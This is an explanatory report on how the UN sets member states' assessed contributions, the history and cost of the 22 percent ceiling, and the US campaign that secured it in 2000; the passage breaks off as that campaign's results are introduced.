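# The 22 percent ceiling on UN contributions and dependence on the two largest payers

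## How does the United Nations decide what each country pays?

The United Nations pays for its core work by billing each of its 193 member states every year for a fixed percentage of the total. The UN General Assembly resolution *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the rates for 2025 to 2027 at 22 percent for the United States and 20.004 percent for China, a combined 42.004 percent. Japan owes the third-largest share, 6.930 percent. Pew Research Center, in *How the United Nations is funded, and who pays the most* (2025), counted 175 states that each owe less than 1 percent.

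The United States owes exactly 22 percent of the UN's core budget because no state's rate may exceed that ceiling, however large its economy. It is the only member whose final rate is at the ceiling. China, which owed about 1 percent in 2000, is now two points below it. (In this report, a point is one percentage point of the bill.) The UN therefore relies on two rival governments for more than two fifths of its core budget. Anyone designing a new international body that needs money from both, such as an inspectorate for an agreement on AI, has to decide whether to copy this arrangement.

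### Who sets the scale

The UN receives assessed contributions, which member states are legally obliged to pay, and voluntary contributions, which governments can cut at any time. UNICEF and the World Food Programme rely entirely on voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions fund the regular budget, which is the yearly budget for the UN's core work. According to Onmanorama (2026), it covers the Secretariat, the General Assembly, the Security Council, the International Court of Justice, political missions and human rights bodies. Peacekeeping has a separate budget.

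Article 17 of the UN Charter requires members to bear the organisation's expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". The Charter sets no percentages or ceiling. The Assembly sets each state's rate in a table called the scale of assessments. It is guided by the principle, which it reaffirms with each new scale, that members should pay broadly according to their capacity to pay.

Two committees prepare the table. The Committee on Contributions is a group of 18 experts who meet for three to four weeks each year, usually in June, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page. They do the calculation and advise the Assembly on it. Their report then goes to the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's budget committee, where all the member governments bargain, and then to the full Assembly. The Fifth Committee has a long tradition of deciding by consensus. Votes are rare, according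 to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, a briefing for the US Congress, and require a two-thirds majority. Each country has one vote, whether it owes 22 percent of the budget or 0.001 percent.

The Assembly adopts a scale for three years at a time. Under rule 160 of its rules of procedure, it does not change the scale sooner unless members' relative capacity to pay has clearly and substantially changed. It adopted the current rates on 24 December 2024. It has asked the Committee on Contributions to review the method again by the session that opens in September 2027, when the rates for 2028 to 2030 will be due.

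The experts have little freedom. The main source for how they work is the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024), which covers the June 2024 session that prepared the current scale. The Committee describes the ceiling and the minimum rate as decisions for the Assembly. It had received no recent guidance from the Assembly on the method, so it applied the one used for every scale since 2001–2003. Because the rules have stayed the same while national economies have changed a great deal, most of the large changes in who pays what since 2001 come from economic growth.

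### From national income to a percentage

The calculation starts with gross national income, the total that a country's residents earn at home and abroad. Each state's share of world income is the first estimate of its capacity to pay. The data lag by two years and are incomplete. For 2022, the latest year in the current scale, the UN's Statistics Division had to estimate the figure for 36 of the 193 members. In 1995 a working group agreed that a measure that also counts transfers, such as the money migrants send home, would be better in theory. By June 2024 only 65 states had supplied that figure for 2022, so the Committee still does not use it.

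The Committee converts each country's income into dollars at market exchange rates unless these would badly distort the result. For the current scale, it made exceptions for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela. Iran sent a deputy foreign minister to argue for the rate that the UN uses in its own transactions. The Committee agreed that the market rate was misleading but chose an inflation-adjusted rate, which gave Iran a higher income than the UN rate would have. Population figures also matter, for a reason explained below, and can be just as contentious. One member wanted the Committee to use Russia's latest census, and another objected that the census counts the people of Crimea.

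The Committee averages each country's income over several years to smooth out booms and slumps. Governments have never agreed on how many years to use. Longer periods keep rates stable, while shorter ones better reflect a country's present condition, which matters to a state that has just had a war or a natural disaster. In 2000 the Assembly decided to use both. The Committee runs the entire calculation once on three years of data (2020 to 2022 for the current scale) and once on six (2017 to 2022), then averages the two results. The Statistics Division told the Committee that this choice affects the outcome more than any other element of the method, and that no period is technically better than another.

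The Committee then applies discounts, starting with one for foreign debt. It assumes that a country repays its external debt over eight years, so it subtracts one eighth of the debt from the country's yearly income and recalculates every country's share. Rich countries do not qualify. The adjustment moves only 0.766 percentage points between states, but it attracts a lot of criticism within the Committee. Critics note that repayment now takes about nine and a half years on average, and that most of the relief goes to upper-middle-income countries, some of which are themselves large lenders. Defenders reply that many poor countries still carry heavy debts, and that those unable to pay them down need the help most.

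Far more money moves through the low per capita income adjustment, the discount for states whose income per person is below the world average. That average is the threshold: $11,897 in the three-year run and $11,473 in the six-year run. Where T is the threshold and y is a poorer state's income per person after the debt deduction, the state's share falls by

80 percent × (1 − y/T).

The 80 percent is called the gradient. If the threshold is $5,000, a state with an income per person of $1,000 is 80 percent below it, so its share falls by 80 percent of 80 percent, or 64 percent. A state just under the threshold gets almost no reduction. The states above the threshold absorb the full reduction in proportion to their incomes. On the 2024 data, they took on 7.897 percentage points from 130 beneficiaries.

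Some members of the Committee think far too many countries qualify for the discount. In the six-year run, 106 of the 133 states that received it were middle-income countries, and the 51 in the upper-middle group received nearly a third of the relief. The World Bank's threshold for a low-income country, $1,053, is less than a tenth of the UN's. Other members answer that the world average is a sensible place to draw the line, and that the discount shrinks automatically as countries grow richer. They have a point, but a state that rises above the threshold at once loses its remaining discount and starts helping to pay for other states' discounts in the same scale.

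The Committee applies three limits at the end of the calculation. Every member pays at least 0.001 percent, which came to $31,509 in 2024. States on the UN's list of least developed countries pay no more than 0.01 percent. Last, the Committee caps every member's rate at 22 percent and spreads any excess over the other members in proportion to their rates, except those at the 0.001 percent floor or held at the 0.01 percent cap.

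### A worked example

This example applies the steps to five invented states. They have 1.02 billion people and a combined income of $10.2 trillion, so the average income, and hence the threshold, is $10,000 per person. Delmar owes $1.6 trillion abroad. Esk is a least developed country, and its rate is capped at 1 percent. With a 22 percent ceiling, the other four states could not cover the remaining 99 percent, so the example uses a ceiling of 30 percent. None of the five is small enough to need the floor.

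| State | Income ($ billion) | Income per person after debt ($) | Share of income (%) | After debt (%) | After low-income discount (%) | After cap on Esk (%) | After ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 3,900 | 39,000 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 30.0 |
| Borland | 2,100 | 15,000 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| Corvia | 1,900 | 19,000 | 18.6 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 22.7 | 26.1 |
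| Delmar | 1,700 | 7,500 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| Esk | 600 | 1,250 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Subtracting $200 billion, one eighth of Delmar's debt, lowers its income to $1,500 billion and slightly raises every other country's share. Delmar is then 25 percent below the threshold and gets a 20 percent discount. Esk is 87.5 percent below and gets a 70 percent discount. These discounts take 7.2 points off the two countries' combined share, all of which are added to the shares of Borland and Corvia.

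Arden is the richest of the five states, but it takes on none of the points from Delmar's discount because it will hit the ceiling in the last step anyway. The ceiling would then shift any points it took on now to all the other states, including Delmar, which would end up paying for part of its own discount. The real method exempts the United States at this stage for the same reason.

The cap lowers Esk's rate from 1.8 points to 1 and spreads the difference over Borland, Corvia and Delmar. The ceiling then cuts Arden's rate from 39 points to 30. The same three states take on those nine points, which raises their combined share from 60 points to 69 and each one's rate by 15 percent. Delmar, a country of below-average income, loses more than half of the three points it had saved. Borland has little more than half of Arden's income but ends up with nearly the same bill.

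The real figures behave in much the same way. These are the results for six members, in percent, as the United Nations report sets them out:

| State | Share of world income | After debt | After low-income discount | After floor | After cap for least developed | After ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 19.316 | 19.374 | 20.004 |
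| Japan | 5.500 | 5.568 | 6.595 | 6.594 | 6.614 | 6.930 |
| India | 3.153 | 3.112 | 1.052 | 1.052 | 1.055 | 1.106 |
| Bangladesh | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Tuvalu | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The low-income step cuts India's rate by two thirds but raises China's, because Chinese incomes have reached the world average. The ceiling lowers the American rate by just over three percentage points.

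In the last column, the increases at the ceiling step should be proportional. Japan's and India's rates both rise by about 4.8 percent, but China's rises by only 3.3 percent. The most likely explanation is that China reached the ceiling in one of the two runs. A result of 22 percent in one run and about 18 percent in the other would average 20.004 percent. The points above China's ceiling would then be spread across the other countries, which fits the slightly larger increases for Japan and India. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but the Committee counts only one country as a beneficiary of the ceiling.

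### From a percentage to a bill

The United Nations' *Assessment of Member States’ advances to the Working Capital Fund for 2025* (2025) contains the bills for that year. The total came to $3.754 billion, and all but $25 million of it was divided according to the regular scale. The American share was $820.4 million and the Chinese share $746.0 million. The UN withholds part of its employees' salaries in place of income tax and credits the money to the member states. China's credit of $66.2 million reduced its bill on the regular scale to $679.8 million. The United States taxes the UN salaries of its own taxpayers, and the UN refunds them the tax, which used up the whole American credit of $72.8 million. As a result, the American bill was about a fifth higher than China's, though the American rate is only a tenth higher.

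The scale sets each country's share of the budget but does not affect the total. For 2026 the Assembly adopted a smaller budget of $3.45 billion, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. China's net bill fell to $641.4 million, according to the United Nations (2026) list of payments, although its rate was the same as the year before.

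Peacekeeping follows a different scale, which starts from the regular one. The UN sorts its members into levels from A to J and gives most of the poorer ones a discount, which reaches 90 percent for the states in level J. The five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) make up level A and pay a surcharge that covers these discounts. In 2025 the surcharge raised their regular rates by about 19 percent. This brought China's peacekeeping rate to about 23.8 percent and the American rate to about 26.2 percent, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024). The figures for 2026 and 2027 are almost identical. The 22 percent ceiling applies only to the regular rate, so peacekeeping rates can exceed it. Together the two countries owe half of the peacekeeping budget.

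### When a state does not pay

Payment is due within 30 days of the UN's notice, which for the regular budget means early or mid-February. The UN classes assessed contributions that are due and still unpaid as arrears from 1 January of the following year. Some governments pay late because they are short of money or because their financial year does not match the UN's, according to Pew Research Center. Withholding means that a state deliberately does not pay all or part of its assessed contribution, often to obtain a change in policy. In its resolution on the current scale, the Assembly urges members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions".

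Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed the contributions it owed for the preceding two full years. The Assembly can let the member keep voting if it accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

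## Why is there a ceiling, and who pays for it?

The UN has never based its richest member's contribution on income alone. When the General Assembly drew up its first scale of contributions in 1946, the war had ruined most other large economies, and the first proposal had the United States paying nearly half of the budget. The United States objected, and the Assembly settled on 39.89 percent. The United Nations report of 2024 lists that rate as the first in an unbroken series of ceilings.

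| Scale | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|
| 1946–1949 | 39.89 |
| 1950–1953 | 39.79, falling to 35.12 |
| 1954–1957 | 33.33 |
| 1958–1961 | 32.51 |
| 1962–1973 | 32.02, falling to 31.52 |
| 1974–2000 | 25.00 |
| 2001 onwards | 22.00 |

The UN General Assembly accepted the principle of a ceiling in 1948 but gave the United States no firm promise about when it would apply. In 1952, the Assembly decided that the largest contributor would pay no more than one third from 1 January 1954. An American position paper for that session called this the first "definite assurance". The paper still advised the delegation to abstain on the new scale, which charged the United States 35.12 percent for 1953.

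The State Department next cited the growth in UN membership as its reason for seeking an American rate of 30 percent. The scale always adds up to 100 percent, so when a new member starts to pay, other members' rates can fall. By 1957 six recent members (Japan, Tunisia, Morocco, Sudan, Ghana and Malaya) owed about 2.11 percent of the budget between them. The Assembly accepted 30 percent as a goal, but the American rate was still 31.52 percent in the early 1970s.

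In 1971 a presidential commission under Henry Cabot Lodge, a former ambassador to the UN, recommended that the United States reduce its share to 25 percent over a period of years while maintaining and even increasing its total contribution. This would have moved some money from assessed contributions to voluntary ones, giving Washington more control over it but saving nothing. *Telegram From the Department of State* (1971) shows that officials thought it a bad time to campaign for the change. The Assembly agreed to it a year later anyway, according to *Holbrooke Gets High-Fives For Dues Reductions* (Lobe 2001), and the new ceiling took effect with the 1974–1976 scale. The cut of 6.5 percentage points was more than twice the size of the one that followed in 2000.

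Between 1956 and 1976 the Assembly applied a second limit, under which no country could pay more per inhabitant than the largest contributor did. Each cut in the American rate therefore lowered the limit for other rich countries. According to a United Nations record of the Fifth Committee's debate, one delegate who wanted the Committee to refuse a third cut called this result "paradoxical", because countries with very high incomes per person gained from a concession to the United States. The Assembly decided in 1974 to abolish the limit per inhabitant but kept the ceiling.

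### Relief for the payer or protection for the organisation

One reason for a ceiling is that the largest payer wants a smaller bill. The other is to protect the organisation from depending on one government. A state has withholding leverage when its not paying would harm the organisation, and the harm is likely to be greater the larger the state's share.

For a time the two reasons can support the same policy, since any cut in the largest share reduces both the bill and the dependence. But they can imply different ceilings. A government that wants relief will look only at its own bill, while someone who wants to protect the organisation will want a ceiling low enough for it to survive the loss of either of the two largest payers. And if the largest payer values its leverage, it may refuse a lower bill that would reduce its influence, a choice Washington faced in 1985.

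Congress acted first, in August 1985, when it adopted an amendment by Nancy Kassebaum, a Republican senator from Kansas. In it, Congress found that the UN and its agencies had "not paid sufficient attention" to their major contributors when they prepared budgets. Congress told the Secretary of State to seek a new rule that would make each state's vote on budget matters proportionate to its contribution. Starting in fiscal year 1987, the United States would pay no more than 20 percent of the budgets of the UN and its agencies until they adopted such a rule.

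Secretary of State George Shultz described the American grievance as "taxation without representation", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No more 'benign neglect'* (1986). The United States paid a quarter of the budget and had one vote, while developing countries together paid 9 or 10 percent and had the two-thirds majority needed to pass a budget. The United States was assessed $210 million out of $842 million for 1986, The Christian Science Monitor reported the following month, so a 20 percent limit would have cut its contribution by about $42 million.

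Under the Kassebaum amendment, Congress was willing to go on paying 25 percent as long as the United States got 25 percent of the votes. The limit of 20 percent was a penalty if the UN refused, not an attempt to lower the ceiling. Congress imposed it without asking the Assembly to change the scale, so the unpaid fifth of the US assessment would have become arrears.

### Palme's proposal

Two months later, at the UN's fortieth anniversary, Olof Palme, the prime minister of Sweden, raised the idea of reducing the maximum share. In *Statement by Prime Minister Olof Palme of Sweden*, Palme (1985) said that no country could find the UN a heavy financial burden and that states withheld money for political reasons. He said a more even distribution would show that the UN belonged to all nations and would make it "less dependent on contributions from any single member State". He acknowledged that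 other countries, including Sweden, would have to pay somewhat more.

The speech is more tentative than its reputation suggests. Palme credited the idea to others, gave no figure, and offered only to take part in discussions. Later accounts give differing figures for his cap. *Background & History*, by Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN and was critical of American policy towards it, puts it at 10 percent. The former UN official Kul Gautam puts it at 10 to 12 percent. These figures may have come from Swedish proposals outside the speech.

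Shultz rejected the idea out of hand, according to Global Policy Forum. If the cap really was 10 percent, he turned down a saving of about $126 million a year on the 1986 assessment, three times what the Kassebaum limit would have saved. A government that only wanted to pay less would have welcomed the offer. Gautam (2017), in *Responding to US Budget Cuts for United Nations*, attributes the refusal to fear of losing leverage over the UN. This is plausible and fits the demand for weighted votes, which would have been worth less to a state paying 10 percent. But Gautam wrote three decades later as an advocate of the proposal, and nothing quoted from Shultz confirms the motive.

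American officials disagreed among themselves. In 1988 Vernon Walters, the ambassador to the UN, told a House subcommittee that the United States should seek a lower assessment if it was not prepared to pay its current one. American arrears had reached $253 million by the end of 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Should Seek Cut in U.N. Contribution Rather Than Be in Arrears*. Walters thought the debts were already reducing American influence, because other members had become unwilling to continue with budget reforms while the largest contributor paid less than half of its dues.

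Other rich countries were reluctant to pay for the UN's independence. Some governments supported Palme, and West Germany argued that the United States should either pay what it owed or accept a lower rate. But in March 1986 the twelve members of the European Community, which together paid 30 percent of the budget, said they would not increase their shares to cover the money the United States was withholding. A government that refused to cover an American shortfall might well have accepted a new scale of contributions, but the extra money would have come from the same treasuries in either case.

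A ceiling of 10 percent would require much more from the other members today, because it would now apply to China as well as the United States and reduce their combined share from 42 percent to 20. The other members together would have to pay about 38 percent more than they do, or some $760 million a year on the 2026 budget. IPS's *Is it Time to End Cheque Book Diplomacy at the UN?* (2018) reported renewed interest in Palme's idea when the first Trump administration planned to reduce American contributions, but the Assembly has never adopted it.

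### Budgets by consensus

The dispute over votes ended in a compromise. Weighted voting had little chance because most members would have lost by it, and the American delegation was willing to settle for consensus. If the Assembly sought a budget every member could accept, instead of passing one by a two-thirds vote, the United States could block a budget it disliked. In return, its delegates offered to pay off the country's arrears. The other members reluctantly agreed in December 1986, in resolution 41/213.

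The resolution did not change the voting rule in the UN Charter. Global Policy Forum calls the arrangement an effective veto, which describes the American aim fairly but overstates the result, because any member can still ask for a vote. Russia did so without warning in December 2024, when the Fifth Committee was about to approve the current scale. The Committee approved the scale by 151 votes to 5, with one abstention, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025*. The European Union complained at the same meeting that votes were becoming more common. Governments decide by consensus out of habit, and will continue only while most of them think that breaking it would hurt them more than a compromise.

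In practice, consensus favours large payers. Any state can object to a budget, but when the objector pays a quarter of it, the others risk not receiving that money. This influence depends on paying too much to be ignored, and hardly at all on the exact percentage. A cut from 25 percent to 22 would have reduced the United States' voting strength by three points under weighted voting, but it caused no measurable loss under consensus, which made a lower ceiling much more attractive to ask for.

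The United States did not keep its side of the deal. The State Department had begun lobbying to restore the money even before the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Dept. to Lobby Congress for U.N. Budget* (1986). The lobbying had little success. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that American withholding from the UN and seven affiliated agencies had grown from a total of about $9 million at the end of fiscal 1985 to $440 million at the end of fiscal 1989.

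Some in Washington concluded that withholding money worked. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, had urged the Reagan administration to use money as pressure. Its paper *U.S. Leverage at the U.N.* argued that the country had gained very little by paying a large share. In the 1987 Assembly, other members voted the same way as the United States only 18.6 percent of the time on average. That figure is a poor measure of influence over budgets, though, since most Assembly votes have nothing to do with money. Heritage also credited the recent reforms to the money Washington had withheld, but Walters, who had to negotiate with the other members, thought that non-payment was stalling them.

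### What the ceiling costs other members

Whatever the ceiling does for the organisation, other members have to make up the difference. The United Nations report gives the number of points that the ceiling moved from the United States to others in each scale since 2007. Adding 22 to each number gives the American rate before the ceiling:

| Scale | American rate before the ceiling (%) | Points moved |
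|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 30.5 | 8.467 |
| 2010–2012 | 27.6 | 5.625 |
| 2013–2015 | 24.5 | 2.489 |
| 2016–2018 | 22.8 | 0.762 |
| 2019–2021 | 23.8 | 1.838 |
| 2022–2024 | 24.8 | 2.841 |
| 2024 update, used for 2025–2027 | 25.3 | 3.283 |

These changes followed the American share of world income, not negotiations between governments. The ceiling stayed at 22 percent throughout, so it moved more points from the United States to other members when that share rose and fewer when it fell. The share shrank until the 2016–2018 scale, when the ceiling made almost no difference, and has since partly recovered.

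To turn points into dollars, it helps to know that the smallest possible contribution, 0.001 percent, came to $34,504 in 2026, according to testimony to Congress by Schaefer (2026). One point is a thousand times that, or about $34.5 million. The ceiling therefore moved about $113 million in 2026 on a budget of $3.45 billion. These are the amounts for eight members, worked out from the rates in the Committee's report:

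| State | Share of world income (%) | Final rate (%) | Final rate compared with income share | Points added at the ceiling step | Cost in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 22.000 | −12% | −3.283 | −113.3 |
| China | 18.448 | 20.004 | +8% | 0.630 | 21.7 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 6.930 | +26% | 0.316 | 10.9 |
| Germany | 4.521 | 5.692 | +26% | 0.261 | 9.0 |
| United Kingdom | 3.170 | 3.991 | +26% | 0.183 | 6.3 |
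| Brazil | 1.864 | 1.411 | −24% | 0.065 | 2.2 |
| India | 3.153 | 1.106 | −65% | 0.051 | 1.8 |
| Nigeria | 0.443 | 0.150 | −66% | 0.007 | 0.2 |

China pays nearly a fifth of the cost of the ceiling on the US contribution. Rich US allies pay most of the rest, but poor countries also contribute unless they are at the minimum rate or held at the cap for least developed countries. Afghanistan and Chad, for example, go from 0.004 to 0.005 percent at this step. Their increase before rounding is tiny, but because the scale has only three decimal places, it can be enough to move a country up by 0.001 percentage points.

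These figures leave out part of the relief because, as the worked example showed, the capped state is also exempt from paying for poorer states' discounts. The American rate before the ceiling is applied, 25.283 percent, is therefore lower than the rate the United States would pay if there were no ceiling.

The Committee does not publish the missing amount, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The low per capita income adjustment moved 7.897 points and raised Japan's rate by 18.4 percent, so the states that shared the cost must have had about 43 percent of world income after the debt adjustment. Including the United States would have raised that to 68 percent, and the American portion of the 7.897 points would have been about 2.9. Without a ceiling, the United States would therefore owe roughly 28 percent of the budget. The total relief is about six points, or a little over $200 million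 a year, nearly twice the amount implied by the table.

States above the income threshold, not poor countries, pay the additional three points, since they have to cover the discounts without help from the largest economy. For Japan, the full cost of the ceiling is about 0.7 points, or $24 million.

### The argument over fairness

Countries were complaining about paying for another country's ceiling before China's rise. According to a United Nations (1997) record of the Fifth Committee, the delegate of Japan, then the second-largest payer, objected in October 1997 to a proposed rate of more than 20 percent when Japan had about 17 percent of the world economy.

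Developing countries are now the loudest critics of the ceiling. Most of them belong to the Group of 77, a bloc that negotiates on the budget together with China. In October 2024, as the Committee began work on the current scale, Uruguay's delegate called the ceiling "a fundamental source of distortion" and said that it had benefited only one state. Egypt, speaking for the African Group, argued that the political circumstances behind the 2000 agreement no longer existed. The American delegate replied that the ceiling had been part of the method since 1945, according to the United Nations' *Chair Calls for Fresh Ideas, Pragmatism to Tackle Many Challenges*.

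Both sides cite accurate facts. The Committee confirms that only one country benefits from the ceiling and that a ceiling has existed from the outset. But the present level dates only from 2001, and the age of a rule does not make it fair. The American reply also does not address the charge that the ceiling breaks the principle of capacity to pay, as any ceiling must. The better defence, which no speaker in the record of the October debate made, would be that the UN is safer when it depends less on one payer.

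The critics' case also has a weakness, because more than two thirds of the members pay less than their share of world income, as Schaefer told Congress, and some of the reductions are far larger than the American one. India's rate is 65 percent below its income share, compared with 12 percent for the United States. Developing countries would answer that capacity to pay includes income per person, so a discount for poverty is consistent with the principle and a discount for being the largest economy is not. Their argument seems stronger, provided one accepts the world average income per person as the line between states that need help and states that should give it.

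China's delegate went further and spoke of "a constant shifting of financial burdens to developing countries". Uganda, for the Group of 77 and China, said that developing countries would pay 30.98 percent of the budget in 2025–2027, more than three times their share ten years earlier. Nearly two thirds of that is China's own contribution. The other developing countries pay about 11 percent, not much more than the 9 or 10 percent that The Christian Science Monitor reported for the developing world in 1986. The burden has shifted mostly to China, mainly because China has grown richer.

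The critics still approved the scale. Egypt's delegate called the ceiling an "aberration" at the final meeting in December 2024, but only Belarus, Comoros, Nicaragua, Russia and Sudan voted against the text, and Russia objected to the population and income statistics. Developing countries have a reason for restraint, because if they reopen the ceiling, rich countries will reopen the low-income discount, which is worth more than twice as many points. When Uganda listed the elements of the method that its group would not allow anyone to change, it included the discount but not the 22 percent ceiling.

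The critics now also cite American arrears. According to a United Nations record, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said in October 2025 that the country that owes more than half of the unpaid contributions "uniquely benefits" from the ceiling.

Rich countries have a separate complaint, that they pay more than their share of world income. Some members of the Committee on Contributions noted in 2022 that most states above the income threshold were paying about 30 percent more than that share. On the newer data, the figure for Japan, Germany and Britain is 26 percent. By the estimate above, the ceiling accounts for about half of Japan's excess, and the discounts for poorer states account for nearly all the rest.

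These members proposed a "safeguard measure", which would limit how far any state's rate could rise above its share of world income. The Committee asked the UN's Statistics Division to test a limit of 20 percent above that share. Japan, with 5.5 percent of world income, would then pay no more than 6.6 percent of the budget, saving about $11 million a year. The Division also tested a version that allowed rates up to 30 percent above a state's income share and 60 percent below it. The upper limit would not lower Japan's rate at present. If the lower limit works as a cap on discounts, India's rate would rise from 1.106 to about 1.26 percent.

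Supporters say the measure would work alongside the existing rules and prevent extreme results. The Statistics Division compared it to the cap for least developed countries, which has operated for years without trouble. The Division rejected a comparison with the "scheme of limits", which restricted how much a state's rate could change from one scale to the next. The Assembly phased out that scheme in the 1990s because it was complicated and created distortions of its own.

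Opponents on the Committee reply that the measure would take back much of what the low-income discount gives, and so depart from the principle of capacity to pay. The arithmetic supports them, because the points taken off Japan and Germany would have to be added to other countries' rates. The United States would still be at its ceiling, and other rich states would be at or near the new limit. That leaves the developing countries and China, whose rate is only 8 percent above its income share and could rise by almost two points before it reached 22 percent. The opponents proposed that any safeguard should instead protect the Group of 77 and China, whose rates had risen the most. In June 2024 the Committee asked for figures on that version too, and in June 2025, according to its United Nations page, it put off the question for another year.

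## How did the United States get its ceiling cut to 22 percent in 2000?

When Richard Holbrooke became American ambassador to the UN in September 1999, the United States owed more than $1 billion in unpaid contributions and was close to losing its vote in the General Assembly. It had also lost its seat on the small advisory committee that examines the UN's budget, and Holbrooke found many governments openly disdainful. He described this in his last days in office, at a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *A Report on the United Nations Reforms* (2001). By then the Assembly had lowered the American rate to 22 percent.

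### What the United States owed

The UN and the United States never agreed on how much the United States owed. In October 2000 the UN put the debt at $1.6 billion, out of about $2.7 billion owed by all members, according to Global Policy Forum's *Chronology of the UN Financial Situation*. Congress was prepared to settle $926 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the UN's included recent bills and Congress was dealing with debts up to September 1997. But Congress also rejected some of the older debt. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, said at the hearing that he believed the United States would never pay these "contested arrears".

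Part of the debt came from a limit that Congress had imposed. In 1994 Bob Dole, a Republican senator, led a bipartisan effort to hold American payments for peacekeeping to 25 percent of the cost, and President Clinton signed the limit into law. It applied to bills that arrived from October 1995 onward. The UN kept charging the United States more than 30 percent, so Washington left about a sixth of each peacekeeping bill unpaid. Holbrooke pointed out that the underpaid bills included those for missions in East Timor and Kosovo, which the United States had supported in the Security Council.

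Arrears alone had not produced a lower ceiling. According to *Assembly adopts United Nations budget*, the Assembly kept the rate at 25 percent when it adopted the scale for 1998–2000, and agreed only to consider reviewing the rate again in 1998, depending on how members were paying. The rate was still 25 percent two years later.

### The Helms-Biden law

In November 1999 Congress offered to pay the UN on certain conditions. The U.S. Congress' *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2000* (Public Law 106-113) sets them out in a part usually called the Helms-Biden law, after Biden and Jesse Helms, the conservative Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Helms traced his interest in the subject to conversations with Nancy Kassebaum, whose 1985 amendment had demanded votes in proportion to payments. He and Biden left the voting rules alone and asked that the United States be charged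 less.

Congress authorised $819 million in three instalments and allowed the president to write off another $107 million that the UN owed the United States.

| Budget year of the money | Amount ($ million) | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 100 | No UN taxes on Americans, standing army, interest on arrears or control of American land |
| 1999 | 475, plus 107 in debt relief | No member pays more than 22 percent of the regular budget or 25 percent of peacekeeping; a separate account for contested arrears |
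| 2000 | 244 | No member pays more than 20 percent of the regular budget; an American seat on the budget advisory committee; new rules on budgets, staff and inspectors |

The conditions for the $100 million mostly prohibited things the UN was not doing. The State Department confirmed in December 1999 that the UN had met them, and paid the money.

The conditions for the 1999 money were much harder. Congress worded the limits of 22 and 25 percent to cover any member, though only the United States was above them. It also wanted the UN to move the contested arrears into an account where they would not count towards the loss of a vote under Article 19. The United States could then leave those debts unpaid indefinitely without risking its vote in the Assembly.

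The secretary of state could waive the demand for a contested-arrears account if the UN had made substantial progress towards it, and could waive the 20 percent limit after consulting Congress. But Congress allowed no waiver for the 22 or 25 percent limits, so if the Assembly had stopped at 23 percent, no American official could have released the money without a new law. This strengthened Holbrooke's position, since he could truthfully tell other governments that he had no authority to accept less.

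The $107 million would also bring the UN no cash, because the president could cancel American claims on the UN only if the UN cancelled an equal amount of American debt.

Biden would have preferred to pay the arrears first and attach conditions to later payments. He went along with Helms because he saw no other way to get the money through Congress. In the Senate debate printed in the Congressional Record (2001), he recalled telling a former House member who disliked the conditions that he would drop his own plan if the critic could raise "one single cent" without them.

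### A year of lobbying

Other governments reacted badly. Suzanne Nossel, who worked on the campaign as Holbrooke's deputy for UN reform, writes in *Retail Diplomacy* (The National Interest) that a Canadian diplomat called the offer "a lump of coal in the Christmas stocking". Members objected to conditions on money that the United States already owed under the Charter. They also worried that Japan or Germany might be next to withhold money, in protest at not having a permanent seat on the Security Council. And every dollar the United States saved would have to come from another member, usually a poorer one.

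The Americans stopped talking about their own rate and began to call for reform of the whole system. Nossel acknowledges that her government "did not care terribly" about reforming the dues structure, but other governments could support reform without seeming to give in to Helms. The campaign also revived US Senator Arthur Vandenberg's 1946 argument that limiting the largest contribution would keep any one country from having too much influence. Washington had shown little interest in that idea when Palme proposed a much lower ceiling in 1985.

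The case for reforming the peacekeeping scale was strong in its own right. The Assembly had devised the scale in 1973 to pay for one mission in the Sinai and had never revised it. The scale divided members into four groups, and most members, including Singapore, Brunei and the United Arab Emirates, still had their original discounts of 80 or 90 percent. Holbrooke carried a laminated card listing what each country paid and showed it to foreign ministers in meetings.

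He still needed six months to get the peacekeeping scale onto the Assembly's agenda. Opponents said a debate would be pointless because no country would agree to pay more. The Americans responded by finding countries that would, and Israel, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Hungary and the Philippines announced at the outset that they would contribute more to peacekeeping. Dozens of other governments wrote letters supporting a review.

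Holbrooke put his case for a lower ceiling to the Fifth Committee on 2 October 2000. He said the aim was "not to shirk our commitments, but to strike a more appropriate balance". Jean-David Levitte, the French ambassador, rejected the request on behalf of the European Union. He said in an interview that the ceiling of 25 percent was "already a great privilege", since the United States had 29 percent of the world economy. Japan, which had just under 15 percent of the world economy and an assessment rate of 20.6 percent, also opposed the request, according to Global Policy Forum.

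Levitte had the stronger argument. If members should pay according to their capacity, the American rate was already too low, and Holbrooke was asking for a bigger exception. Japan could complain on the same principle that it paid too much, and by November it planned to ask for its own rate to be cut to 17 percent.

The Americans then lobbied other governments one by one. Holbrooke counted more than 300 meetings with other ambassadors in the last year alone, and his colleague Donald Hays more than 500. The State Department sent over 800 cables telling embassies to press the matter. Near the end, the secretaries of defence and the treasury called their counterparts abroad. The United States also took account of a government's position on dues when it chose between qualified candidates for posts in international bodies.

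The results varied:

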